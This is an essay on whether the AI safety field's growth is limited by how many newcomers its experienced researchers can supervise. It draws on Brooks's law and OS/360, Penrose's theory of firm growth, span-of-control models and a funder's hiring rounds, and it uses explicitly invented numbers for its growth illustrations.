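# Management and Absorptive Capacity as Limits on the Growth of the AI Safety Field

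## The claim that supervision limits how fast the field can grow

AI safety is work to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and policy work on the rules that AI companies should follow. The field is young and small, and many people in it want it to be far larger. Some of its funders and organization leaders doubt that more money or applicants would achieve that. They think the field can grow only as fast as its experienced people can supervise newcomers.

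People who make this claim argue that someone new to research can seldom tell which questions deserve months of work. Somebody else has to do the scoping, which means turning a broad research question into a project with a clear aim, first steps, a time limit and a way to tell whether it worked. Newcomers also make mistakes they cannot yet see, such as a bug that happens to produce the expected result, and somebody has to catch them. Both jobs fall to experienced people. Supervision is the time they spend directing, checking and teaching less experienced colleagues, and each of them can do it well for only a few people at once. It takes the most time during ramp-up, the period in which a new hire takes up more of colleagues' time than he or she saves them. Employers cannot quickly hire more supervisors, because most supervisors learned the work by doing it under someone else.

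If this is right, supervision is the field's binding constraint, the only input whose increase would raise output now. It then sets the field's absorptive capacity, which is how many new people or how much new money the field can use well in a given time. This is a stronger claim than saying that senior people are busy, which is true nearly everywhere. It implies that if money and applicants both doubled tomorrow but the supervisors stayed the same, the amount of good work would hardly change. John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a training programme for new researchers, made nearly the same claim after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

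AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams that work on the companies' own models. Outside the companies, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research do mainly technical work, while others, such as GovAI, study policy. Governments have their own bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises donors, describes all three as small teams that need to grow fast. Fellowships are training programmes, often about three months long, in which newcomers carry out projects under experienced researchers. Most of those in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require no doctorate. The experienced researchers usually propose the projects. Applicants to four such programmes, for example, choose from lists of projects and mentors,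 which Garg collected in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Funders pay for much of the work outside companies and governments. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is itself short of staff to judge proposals. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from it.

Supervision in each of these places requires someone whose judgement others trust to spend time on someone whose judgement is still forming. In a company team, that may mean an hour on a junior engineer's experiment, and at a funder, an hour on a junior colleague's case for a grant.

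What the field could do with more money has recently become a practical question. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI also goes public. That figure covers every cause, and nobody knows how much of it will reach AI safety.

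*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a scenario for this. In its central version, yearly funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion. Capacity catches up in 2033, after about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. The scenario illustrates what the claim would mean in dollars, but it isn't evidence for the claim, because the field's capacity is one of the model's assumptions.

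### Five things that could run short

Supervision is one of at least five things that could limit how fast the field grows. The others are money, applicants, research ideas and the ability to tell in advance who will do good work. Each leads to a different prediction about the effect of more money or more applicants.

| What runs short | If money doubled | If applicants doubled | What would help |
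|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Employers hire good people they had turned away, and output rises | More good people go without a post | Larger or more numerous grants |
| Applicants | Pay rises, and employers outbid one another for the same people | Vacancies fill | Outreach, courses, better pay for entrants |
| Supervision | Money waits, or goes into bidding for the same senior people | Acceptance rates fall while the number of places stays put | More supervisors, or more juniors for each |
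| Research ideas | More people crowd onto the same few questions | The same, unless newcomers bring questions of their own | New research agendas |
| Ability to judge people | Posts stay empty, or weak projects get funded | Sorting takes longer and more good people slip through | Work trials, references from trusted colleagues |

A shortage of money is fairly easy to recognize, because employers can name the people they would hire next week if they had the money. A shortage of applicants is also easy to see, because few people answer advertisements. The remaining three are hard to tell apart from outside, because in all of them money can go unspent while organizations turn newcomers away. A falling acceptance rate at a fellowship is therefore not enough to identify which of the three is the cause.

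To identify the shortage, one has to look at what a supervisor lacks. If she has projects she wants done but no time to direct them, supervision is short. If she has time but cannot think of a project worth giving to anyone, ideas are short. If she has time, projects and many applicants, but no confidence that any particular applicant could do the work, the shortage is in the ability to judge people.

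Calling the problem a "talent" shortage obscures its cause. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found shortages in most kinds of role, with causes that differ by role. A leader who says that talent is the bottleneck might mean that too few people apply, that too few people can supervise those who do, or that nobody can identify the good ones. Spending more on recruitment is a sensible response to the first problem but does almost nothing about the other two.

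The possible constraints also affect one another. Scoping projects takes ideas as well as time, so a researcher who can think of only two good beginner's projects a year is short of both. An organization with no time to train people needs recruits who can work alone from the start, and they are harder to identify than recruits who learn fast. Relieving the binding constraint can immediately make another one binding, and the binding constraint can differ between two organizations in the same city. This list is also incomplete. MATS Research heard of large organizations that had the capacity to take people on but could not hire because of internal head-count rules.

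### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows why the number of supervisors might matter so much. None of its numbers describes the real field.

Suppose there are 100 supervisors, each with four juniors. Four is then their span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager, and the field has 400 juniors. A third of them, about 133, finish their training each year. Most of those go on to do research without directing anybody, or leave for other work. A quarter, about 33, become supervisors. The next year begins with 133 supervisors and room for 533 juniors, and the cycle repeats. In general:

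growth rate = span × share of juniors finishing each year × share of finishers who become supervisors − share of supervisors who leave

With no departures, this gives a growth rate of 4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, or 33% a year, which means each supervisor produces one new supervisor every three years. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1.333), or about 2.4 years.

The formula does not include the number of applicants. In the first year, the field has about 267 places to offer, half left free by juniors who finished and half created by the new supervisors. It accepts 13% of applicants if 2,000 apply and just under 7% if 4,000 apply, and there are 533 juniors afterwards in both cases. Extra money has no effect either, unless somebody uses it to change a quantity in the formula, for instance by paying supervisors enough to stay.

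Changing those quantities has a large effect:

| Case | Juniors at the start | New supervisors in the first year | Net yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 33 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Twice the applicants | 400 | 33 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Six juniors per supervisor | 600 | 50 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Half of juniors finish each year | 400 | 50 | 50% | 1.7 years |
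| Three in eight finishers become supervisors | 400 | 50 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Starting case, with 10% of supervisors leaving each year | 400 | 33 | 23% | 3.3 years |

Because the number of juniors per supervisor, the speed of training and the share of finishers who become supervisors multiply together, raising any one of them by half raises growth by half. In practice, raising one may lower another. If supervisors took on six juniors each but gave them so little attention that only one finisher in six went on to supervise, the field would again gain 33 new supervisors a year, with 200 more people in training than before.

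Departures reduce growth by more than their number suggests because the loss compounds. If ten of the 100 supervisors leave in the first year, the net gain falls from 33 to 23. After ten years, the field would have about 1,780 supervisors at 33% annual growth, but about 810 at 23%. Retaining supervisors therefore matters a good deal in this model. A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher to a company bears the full loss, even if the researcher still works on safety.

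### What the model takes for granted

The arithmetic is only as good as four assumptions behind it, and each is open to doubt.

A supervisor who directs four juniors might be able to direct six or eight if someone else took over the planning, scheduling and routine troubleshooting. The claim depends on the assumption that every supervisor directs four, however experienced the juniors are and whatever help the supervisor has. Supervisors would have to try larger groups to find out how many juniors they can direct before the work suffers.

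The claim that supervision limits the field's growth assumes that there will be no new tools, that the work will still require juniors, and that a junior will need as much checking in the tenth year of growth as in the first. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could ease the limit by taking over tasks that supervisors now give to juniors, or tighten it by adding to the work that experienced people have to check. If agents did much of the research, the number of people in the field would also be a poor measure of its growth.

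The illustration assumes that no managers come from outside the field, so every new supervisor has to be promoted from within it. This is a strong assumption, because many people at universities already direct research groups. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post, urges funders to approach senior academics with grants and get entire computer science groups to change their focus. A group recruited this way would bring its own supervisor. In the illustration, ten such arrivals a year would offset the first year's departures, but they would offset a smaller share of departures as the field grew.

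The last assumption is that all applicants are equally good, as are all supervisors and all projects. Without it, it is no longer exactly true that extra applicants change nothing. A programme with twice as many applicants might find juniors who need less help or are more likely to go on to supervise. If their conversion rate rose from 25% to 30%, the field would gain 40 supervisors in the first year instead of 33. More applicants can therefore help even where supervision is the binding constraint, but only if the programme can recognize the better ones.

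## IBM's OS/360 project and Brooks's law

Software managers were complaining about the burden of newcomers decades before anyone worked on AI safety. The best-known version came from IBM, which launched the System/360 family of mainframe computers in 1964. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the System/360 project, took over its operating system, OS/360, in February 1964 and ran it for about a year, according to The Shape of Code's *Rereading The Mythical Man-Month* (2023).

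Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that OS/360 came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including clerks and machine operators, and the work from 1963 to 1966 took perhaps 5,000 person-years. According to The Japan Times' *Why big IT projects go wrong* (2013), IBM was rich enough to keep adding programmers, and the problems got worse as it did.

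One decision that Brooks regretted shows why adding people was tempting. OS/360 needed written specifications of what it would do for its users. The manager of architecture had ten good people who could write them in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would have little to do in the meantime, and he said they could write the specifications on time with the architects coordinating. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, and Brooks estimated that the incoherent design added a year to debugging. He had passed over the ten architects, who were the scarce input, partly to keep the other 150 people busy.

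### How new people slow a project down

The rule Brooks drew from this experience became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification.

The man-month in Brooks's title is the work one person does in a month. Managers planned as if six people working for two months would get as much done as two people working for six. Brooks agreed that the two cost the same but denied that they get the same amount done. More people can pick a field of cotton in proportionally less time because they don't need to talk to one another, but programmers have to make their pieces fit together and do much of their debugging in sequence.

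Adding people to a late project creates extra work. Someone who already knows the project has to teach them its technology, its aims and the plan of work, and Brooks assumed that this effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The manager also has to divide the work again. If a job was split into three parts and now needs five, the new parts won't match the old ones neatly, so the team loses some of the work it has already done and needs longer to test the result.

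Adding people also increases the amount of communication needed. If every member of a team of n people has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people, 45 for ten, and 1,225 for fifty. Few organizations let the number get that high. If fifty people are split into ten teams of five and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 145 pairs, with 100 inside the teams and 45 among the leaders.

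### Brooks's example, with the sums filled in

Brooks imagines a job of 12 man-months, which three people should finish in four months. They reach the first milestone after two months instead of one. If only that first stage was underestimated, nine man-months of work remain, and the same three people would finish a month late. To keep the original deadline, the manager needs 4.5 people for the remaining two months, so he adds two more.

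One of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two do two man-months of work, which leaves seven for a team of five. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined, but training alone doesn't produce that result:

| What happens after month two | Man-months left after month three | Months from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 6 | 5 |
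| Two people join, counting only training | 7 | 4.4 |
| Four people join, counting only training | 7 | 4 |
| Two people join, and reorganizing adds three man-months | 10 | 5 |

If the only time lost were to training, the larger team would finish more than two weeks earlier than the original three. Redividing the work and testing it longer would have to add about three man-months to cancel that gain. Brooks says "substantially more than 7" man-months remain, but gives no exact figure. Even by his own account, adding the two people doesn't change the finish date, so it doesn't make the project later.

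The same assumptions, with one person training all the newcomers, give a general condition. Adding people saves time only if:

months left without them > (months of training × (newcomers + 1) + extra man-months of work) ÷ newcomers

In the example, the right-hand side is (1 × 3 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3 months, which equals the time left, so the manager gains nothing by adding two people. Adding them would have helped with six months left and hurt with one month left.

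Brooks also considers a worse case, in which the whole job was underestimated and 18 man-months remain. Three people would finish at the end of month eight. The manager adds six people to meet the deadline, and Brooks is sure that the project will end later than it would have with the original three, but he leaves the calculation to the reader. If training were the only delay, nine people would finish about 4.8 months into the project. Other effort lost by adding people would have to reach 29 man-months to push them past month eight, which is more than the 24 man-months the whole job takes. A loss that large is hard to believe unless the manager panics and keeps adding people, which Brooks thought the manager would be tempted to do.

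The month of training is also doubtful. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, called it "absurdly conservative", because three people could hardly have done enough in two months for a newcomer to need a month to learn it. If training took a week, the break-even point in the first case would fall from three months to 1.9. Most of the remaining delay would come from reorganizing the work, and Brooks didn't estimate that part.

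### The surgical team

Brooks preferred small teams of excellent programmers, but he thought they were too slow for a system as big as OS/360, which required 5,000 person-years of work. He generously assumed that each member of a ten-person team would be seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that easier communication would add another factor of seven. The team would still need 5,000 ÷ (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and by then the product might be obsolete.

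Brooks's answer, borrowed from Harlan Mills, was to organize programmers like a surgical team. One expert, the "surgeon", designs the program, writes and tests the code, and writes the documentation. A less experienced copilot knows all the code and argues with the surgeon about the design. Eight others support the surgeon: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

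Extra people help in this arrangement because the surgeon doesn't have to divide the design among them. The surgeon also settles disagreements alone, which reduces negotiation. Brooks thought that 200 people could work in 20 such teams, with one architect for the whole system and only the 20 surgeons needing to coordinate. There would then be 190 pairs of people coordinating, compared with 19,900 if all 200 had to talk to one another. His evidence was thin, though, because he cited only one small trial, which had gone extremely well.

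A field that is short of supervisors could use Brooks's surgical teams to get more out of its experts, but it wouldn't quickly gain more experts. Brooks wanted a surgeon to have great talent and ten years' experience, and each team has only one copilot learning the surgeon's job.

### What the tests found

The law is hard to test on real projects, because nobody knows when a late project would have finished without the extra people. McConnell describes a typical case in which a team plans to finish in 12 months, adds two people in month 11, promises delivery in month 14 and delivers in month 16. The developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law, but the original estimate may have been unrealistic. McConnell cites a survey in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120%. A project that seems three weeks from release may have six months to go, long enough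 for newcomers to become useful.

Simulation avoids this problem because it can run the same project twice. Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The dynamics of software project staffing*, used a model of software development to reproduce the staffing of a real project. He and Stuart Madnick later extended the model to cover Brooks's law, adding a learning curve for newcomers and the work of training and communication. In their simulations, adding people always made a late project more expensive but did not always delay it further. Adding them early was much safer, because they had time to make up for the work lost in their first weeks. Such results depend on what the modellers assume about learning. Another modeller, Stutzke, checked his simulation against a real project that had fallen behind midway. Its managers doubled the staff and still met the original deadline, which is direct evidence that Brooks's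 law is not universal, though from only one project.

Hsia, Hsu and Kung similarly found in 1999 that adding people always raised a project's cost, but delayed it only when some tasks had to wait for others (quoted in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*). QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* has similar results, though it relies on the database of a company that sells estimation tools, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Its large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average, but they cost more and had more defects.

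Open-source software, which volunteers and paid programmers write together in public, is the obvious place to look for large teams that work. The programmer Eric Raymond argued that open-source contributors work on separable pieces and send their changes to a small core group, so only the core group bears the full burden of communication. In *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law*, Schweik and English (2007) classified 107,747 projects on the hosting site SourceForge and compared team size with success in 46,374 that had made at least one release. Success meant, roughly, three releases over at least six months and some sign that people were downloading the software. About 26% of one-person projects succeeded, compared with 58% of those with six developers and 74% of those with eleven. Each additional developer was associated with 1.24 times the odds of success.

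Schweik and English admit that successful projects may attract more developers, and their data, a snapshot from 2006, can't show whether having more developers led to success or resulted from it. They measured whether a project survived, not whether extra people sped it up. Just over 90% of the successful projects had ten developers or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about projects the size of OS/360.

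*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote et al., 2022) measured output per person in a large set of GitHub projects and found that it fell as teams grew. On six of the study's eight measures, output per person was highest in a team of one. According to the summary in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), Gote and colleagues concluded that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development.

That conclusion goes too far, because a fall in average output per person doesn't establish Brooks's law. The law holds only if an extra person reduces the team's total output, at least until the deadline. Ten people who each produce 60% of what they would alone still produce six times as much as one person working alone.

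Researchers disagree even about whether output per person falls as a team grows. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that the total output of open-source teams grows faster than their size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews the conflicting results, including a finding that such gains start to shrink above ten members. It also describes evidence that teams are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and the rest contribute occasionally, an arrangement much like Brooks's surgical team.

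### From one project to a research field

The communication formula applies within a research team but not across a whole field, because groups that study unrelated questions may never need to speak. If 100 newcomers form twenty separate groups of five, they create 200 pairs of people who have to communicate. If they join an existing team of 100 in which everybody coordinates with everybody else, they add 14,950.

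Redividing work also takes less effort, because fellowship projects are usually separate and no colleague has to give up part of a half-finished one. But somebody has to scope each project first. Brooks's example leaves out this scoping because the 12 man-months of work are already defined when the newcomers arrive.

The largest difference is that a field has no single delivery date. Brooks's two newcomers have to make up for the time spent training them within a couple of months. A researcher who needs a year to become useful can make up for it over a career, if they stay in the field. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years face something like a deadline, so for them slow training is a more serious objection to hiring beginners.

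Without a deadline, ramp-up limits the speed of a field's growth more than its eventual size. In Brooks's notes, reproduced in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimates that a large software project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year, and that faster growth would strain its informal working relationships. Fernando Corbató of MIT warned that a long project should expect to lose 20% of its people each year. At both rates, a project with 100 people would have to take in 50 newcomers in a year, 20 of them to replace people who left. These are managers' judgements about software in the 1960s and 1970s, so they don't establish a safe growth rate for AI safety.

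A research field with many applicants waiting could face the same pressure that led Brooks to hand the specifications to 150 programmers. The damage would probably spread less, though. Everyone on OS/360 had to build on the same poor specifications, while a badly scoped research project mainly wastes the time of its researchers and their supervisors.

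## Edith Penrose's firms: growth, span of control and absorptive capacity

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a company can expand in any one period only as far as its existing managers can plan and carry out the expansion, even if it has plenty of capital, machines and job applicants.

A growing firm needs people to choose new markets, plan new plants and show new staff how the company works. Penrose thought these people had to know the firm and be used to working together, which they could learn only on the job. Even a talented outsider lacks this experience when hired. Existing managers also limit how many new managers the company can take on, because they have to greet, install and instruct each one, as Mahoney (2009) summarizes her argument in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*. A firm that expands faster than its people can gain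 this experience becomes less efficient.

This limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. Once the new plant is running and its staff know their jobs, the managers who set it up have time for another project, and some of the recruits can now train others. Penrose saw nothing in the nature of a firm that would stop it expanding indefinitely. She even thought spare managerial time encouraged growth, since firms look for ways to use it. Buying another company allows faster growth, but the buyer's managers still have to absorb what they have bought.

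### The Hercules Powder Company

Penrose spent six weeks in 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, which was created when American courts broke up DuPont in 1912. She meant the case to illustrate her book but left it out to save space. Penrose (1960), in *The Growth of the Firm*, reports that Hercules started in 1913 with 1,000 employees and made only explosives. By 1956 it had 11,365 employees and also made ingredients for lacquers, paper, insecticides and plastics. Its workforce had grown by about 5.8% a year, and it had paid for nearly all its expansion out of its own earnings.

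Some of this growth began with underused staff. One Hercules plant that processed cotton linters, the fuzz left on cotton seeds, could not get enough of them in the 1950s to keep its staff busy. In 1956 Hercules bought a small company that made food ingredients from wheat flour, partly to give those staff work.

Hercules executives disagreed about what had kept the company from growing faster. Many junior executives blamed its reluctance to raise outside money. One senior executive blamed a lack of profitable opportunities rather than of money or staff ability, since Hercules had shown during the war how much more it could do. Another said, "Give us the men, and we will do the job."

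Penrose's conclusion about Hercules does not fit her theory well. She thought that the company had rarely made full use of its managers and technical staff, and that its administration could have expanded much faster. Hercules grew slowly because it was cautious about entering branches of chemistry its people did not know. When cheap plastics made from petrochemicals began to displace its cellulose plastics after the Second World War, it had too little experience with petrochemicals to make them. It did not enter the petrochemical field in earnest until long after the field had become important, and then relied largely on processes it had developed itself.

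Penrose still counted this as a limit set by existing staff. She argued that executives saw few profitable opportunities because they did not know the unfamiliar fields well enough to be confident in them. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because busy managers and idle managers both seem to confirm it. The two cases also call for different remedies. Overworked managers need someone to take over some of their work, whereas Hercules needed people who knew petrochemicals and directors willing to trust them. A research organization whose senior staff have free time but understand only one line of work has the same problem as Hercules, and hiring assistants would not solve it.

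### Tests of the Penrose effect

Penrose's theory predicts that a firm should grow more slowly after a period of unusually fast growth, because it has not had time to develop enough managers. Economists call this the Penrose effect, and researchers can test for it using employment records. A slowdown alone is weak evidence for the effect, since growth usually returns to a more ordinary rate after a few exceptional years, whatever the cause. A more informative test is whether the slowdown is worse where experienced managers are scarce or newcomers take longer to train.

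Danchi Tan and Joseph Mahoney studied Japanese manufacturers that set up operations in the United States. In a working paper, Tan and Mahoney (2003) found that these firms generally did not sustain high employment growth for two periods in a row. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005) reported that fast growth reduced later growth in industries with high levels of globalization, unionization and tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down.

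Tan and Mahoney's next study, *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (2007), had more mixed results. It compared employment growth in two successive three-year periods for 118 investments by 92 firms. Average growth fell from 186% in the first period to 47% in the second, but little can be concluded from this because new operations start small. On average, the firms that grew fastest in the first period grew no more slowly than the others in the second, and if anything slightly faster.

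The predicted slowdown did appear among firms that had sent few expatriates from Japan when they set up, and in industries whose sales were hard to predict. Firms with a longer history in Japan sustained their growth better, perhaps because they had established routines that new staff could learn. Experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference.

The expatriates are the closest thing in this study to supervisors in a research field. They knew the parent company and could teach local recruits how it worked, and they made up about a tenth of the staff on average. But the study's estimates imply that even an operation with no expatriates would grow only about three percentage points less in the second period for every extra 100 points of growth in the first. The result for expatriates also weakened when Tan and Mahoney tested all the conditions together, and firms with ambitious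 plans may simply have sent more of them.

Tan and Mahoney describe the earlier research as supportive but not robust. In two of the studies, American companies that franchised grew faster than those that opened their own outlets, which require more of the parent company's managers. The research as a whole suggests that rapid growth can cause trouble when a firm has few experienced people, but it does not support a general rule that fast-growing firms must slow down.

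### How many people one manager can direct

Penrose did not say how many newcomers one manager could handle. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas had tried to work out a number in a chapter reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). He argued that managers underestimate their load because they count the people who report to them but not the relationships among those people.

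Suppose Tom manages Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with them as a pair, and Graicunas counted this twice, because Dick behaves differently when Harry is there and Harry behaves differently when Dick is there. Finally, Tom has to bear in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. That makes six relationships for two subordinates. With n subordinates there are:

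- n relationships between the manager and one subordinate
- n(n − 1) relationships between one subordinate and another, counted in both directions
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, because each subordinate can be present with any combination of the others

Together they come to n(2^(n−1) + n − 1). Graicunas also gave a minimum count, in which each pair or group appears only once.

| Subordinates | Maximum count | Minimum count |
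|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 12 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

Graicunas concluded that, except in routine work, a manager should have at most five subordinates and probably only four. He assumed that a supervisor could keep track of at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 group relationships, which are the numbers his formula gives for four subordinates. The limit therefore comes from his assumption rather than from the formula.

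The count also overstates the work. It includes every possible group, although most never meet, and it counts a passing opinion about a colleague the same as a weekly meeting with the boss. Graicunas allowed larger spans where subordinates' work was unconnected. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Similarly, if a mentor's fellows all have separate projects, a fifth fellow mostly adds one more project to follow and whatever help that fellow needs.

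Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, starts from the problems that people meet in their work. In his model, workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists who know how to solve harder ones. The specialists' time then goes only to cases that need their knowledge. A simplified version gives the span of control as:

span = manager's hours available ÷ (problems per worker × share the worker can't solve × hours of help per problem)

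As an invented example, suppose a manager has 20 hours a week for helping people, each worker meets ten problems a week, and each problem that reaches the manager takes an hour. If workers solve 80% of their problems alone, the manager can support ten of them. If they solve 60%, the manager can support only five, and at 90% the number rises to 20. Halving the time each answer takes would also double the span. On this view, no single span is right for all managers, and training or better tools can raise the limit a lot.

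Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work has confirmed many of the main implications of such models. The models' assumption that workers know when they are stuck fits research supervision less well, because a newcomer who hasn't noticed a mistake won't ask for help. The supervisor therefore has to look for mistakes, which takes time even when nobody asks a question.

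Large companies have moved well past Graicunas's limit. Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, used a pay survey of more than 300 large American firms to find out who reported to whom. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 8.2 in 1998, and the median from four to seven. On Graicunas's maximum count, going from four subordinates to eight multiplies the relationships by about 25, but it is hard to believe that the job became 25 times as demanding in twelve years.

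General Electric is an example of the change. According to a 1922 article that Graicunas quoted, its president thought eight or nine direct subordinates were too many and was reorganizing to have four or five. In 2002 its chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, removed a layer of management so that four more business heads would report to him, a net increase of three direct reports.

The chief executives in the survey do not seem to have supervised everyone more closely. Rajan and Wulf found that division heads who moved nearer the top had more authority and stronger financial incentives, which may have reduced the need to check on them. Company growth, mergers and new kinds of position explained only part of the change. Better information technology might explain the rest, but Rajan and Wulf did not test this. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012) later found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* that most of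 the added positions belonged to functional managers, who run an activity such as finance across the whole company, and not to general managers.

These studies show that spans can widen, but not that the firms performed better as a result. They also cover senior executives with decades of experience, so they provide little evidence about how many first-time researchers one person can teach.

### What "absorptive capacity" meant first

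Research on innovation used the term "absorptive capacity" in a different sense before people in AI safety applied it to newcomers and money. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially.

That ability depends largely on what the firm's people know about related subjects. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming. Similarly, a company that does its own research can make better use of discoveries made elsewhere. A company that neglects a subject early may later be unable to catch up, because it can no longer tell which new findings matter. This describes Hercules's trouble with petrochemicals better than a shortage of managers'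 time does.

A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can learn. Some firms rely on "gatekeepers", people who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation and need to know who in the firm could use it. People who share a specialized language communicate easily but may become worse at learning from outsiders.

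A group can have a high absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's sense and a low one in the AI safety sense. Five expert researchers, for example, might understand every important new paper in their field but have time to train only one newcomer a year. Conversely, a large training programme might have room for a hundred newcomers but nobody able to judge an unfamiliar research idea.

In AI safety, "absorptive capacity" still implies that an organization's existing knowledge limits what it can take in, and that the organization has to build that knowledge before it needs it. A funder that wants to support a new kind of research next year may have to hire someone who understands it now. The AI safety usage also emphasizes the time needed to direct and train people, which is closer to Penrose.

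### When extra money goes into pay

The labour market as a whole can similarly limit what extra funding achieves. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the supply of scientists and engineers responds only weakly to pay. When the American government spends more on research, employers therefore compete for many of the same people, and a significant fraction of the extra money goes into higher wages.

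Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He therefore concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces might be 30 to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no government money, so they may do less research.

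Other evidence is more favourable to public funding. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that favours such funding, cites a World Bank working paper which found that government money significantly increases investment in research and development. It also cites Cockburn and Henderson, who reviewed more than 60 articles and found a convincing case for high returns to public science in the life sciences. The World Bank result does not really answer Goolsbee, because investment in dollars rises when salaries rise, even if the same people do the same amount of work.

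Even on Goolsbee's figures, most of the research credited to extra spending is real, so his finding doesn't show that new money for AI safety would be wasted. A funder should expect part of the money to go to higher pay for existing researchers, but that could still be useful if it kept experienced supervisors from leaving. Higher pay should also attract more people to the field over time, though somebody would have to train them.

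### Whether the limit can move

These theories differ on whether a supervisor with four juniors can take on four more. Graicunas expected trouble because human attention is limited, and he would have wanted a second supervisor unless the juniors' projects were separate. Penrose's argument suggests waiting until the first four need less help. In Garicano's model, the supervisor could take all eight immediately if the juniors could solve enough of their problems themselves, or if someone wrote down answers to common questions.

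The answer probably differs across parts of supervision. Routines work best on problems that recur across projects, and a colleague, a course or a good software tool could take over many of those. Deciding whether an unfamiliar research question deserves six months of someone's time is harder to turn into a routine, because the considerations change with each question. A supervisor might therefore be able to help eight people carry out their projects but find good projects for only four.

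## Coefficient Giving: a funder short of staff, 2018 to 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has struggled to hire enough grantmakers, who investigate people and projects that need money and recommend which of them to support. It ran large hiring rounds in 2018, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and in 2026. Both times it had money to give away and many more applicants than posts.

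### The 2018 hiring round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts to investigate possible grants and study which causes to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the round, reviewed it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Applicants faced a résumé screen, three work tests, an interview and a three-month trial in the office. More than a hundred of them had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the funder's mission. The staff selected the 58 who did best on the tests and invited 17 to a trial, in which 12 took part. They hired four of the 12, plus one applicant who did so well on the tests that no trial was needed.

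Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had described the plan for managing the recruits in *Hi, I’m Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* (2018). People who had been analysts for a while would manage them, and he named four likely managers. Managers would meet each recruit about once a week and give detailed feedback on assignments, which for the first few months would serve mainly as training. He said the purpose of the hiring was more to have a strong team several years later than to make better grants soon.

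Muehlhauser concluded that the available talent was strong but that Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak, partly because nobody had defined the work well enough to hand it over. The funder wanted analysts to evaluate its past grants and examine the assumptions behind its choice of causes. Its staff had done little of this, so they had no finished examples to show the trialists. The trialists were unsure how the staff would judge them, and found the trial more stressful than Muehlhauser had realized. He thought it could take years to write the missing guides and examples.

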